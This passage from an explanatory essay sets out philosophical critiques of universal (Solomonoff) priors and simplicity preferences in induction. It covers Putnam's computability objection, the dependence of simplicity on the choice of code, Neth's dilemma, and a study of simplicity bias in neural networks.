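Earlier in 2026, Sterkenburg raised doubts about universal priors in general. He compares the hope for an optimal predictor to an argument by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed but tried to show that it succeeds if any method does. Sterkenburg explains that, by Putnam's argument, a predictor that keeps up with every computable method can't itself be computable, so it falls outside the class of methods it was meant to be compared with. Ebtekar and colleagues present their predictor as an ideal for unlimited computing power, which acknowledges this problem but doesn't solve it.

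He also questions whether such priors express a preference for simplicity. In the usual definition, the machine reads fair coin flips, so a program's probability falls with its length. But any other computable source yields the same class of priors, provided it gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. With a biased coin, for example, two programs of equal length can have very different probabilities, so a program's length no longer determines its probability.

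Conversely, almost any preference can look like a preference for simplicity. If a prior gives the string 1011 a probability of 1/2, we can define a code that stores 1011 as a single bit, which makes the string simple under that code. Ebtekar and colleagues also point out that a suitable code turns any prior into a bias towards short descriptions, so they replace absolute simplicity with accessibility. Their argument gives a reason to try to perform about as well as short programs, because those are the alternatives one could realistically have used, but it is not evidence that a short program generated the data.

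*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that defenders of universal priors must choose between convergence and computable approximation. Ebtekar and colleagues avoid part of this dilemma because they answer the charge of arbitrariness with background information instead of convergence. But anyone who wants to use their prior still needs an approximation, which their theorem does not cover.

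Sterkenburg applies the same caution to neural networks. He discusses a 2025 study in which Chris Mingard and colleagues found that networks with random parameters are much more likely to compute functions that a standard compression algorithm can shorten. He finds this interesting, but thinks it shows a bias towards one particular kind of simplicity. Calling that an approximation of *the* universal prior adds little, and researchers would still have to find out which data the bias suits.

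A more general worry is that every argument for simplicity is circular. The philosopher John Norton holds that "simple" stands in for background facts about a subject, so a preference for simple hypotheses works only where those facts hold. Sterkenburg thinks his argument for simple classes, described earlier, is not circular. Its guarantees are strongest if the classes the learner favoured contain a good hypothesis, but they hold even if those classes don't.

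Sterkenburg discusses a textbook method that weights each individual hypothesis by its description length. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, who wrote the textbook, conclude that no hypothesis is inherently better at generalising than another. The guarantee depends on the learner choosing the language before seeing the data. A body that exists before the data arrive could meet this condition, which is an advantage of Bennett's appeal to embodiment. A reference machine or a code for naming coins could also meet it, if nobody adjusts the machine or code after the data arrive.
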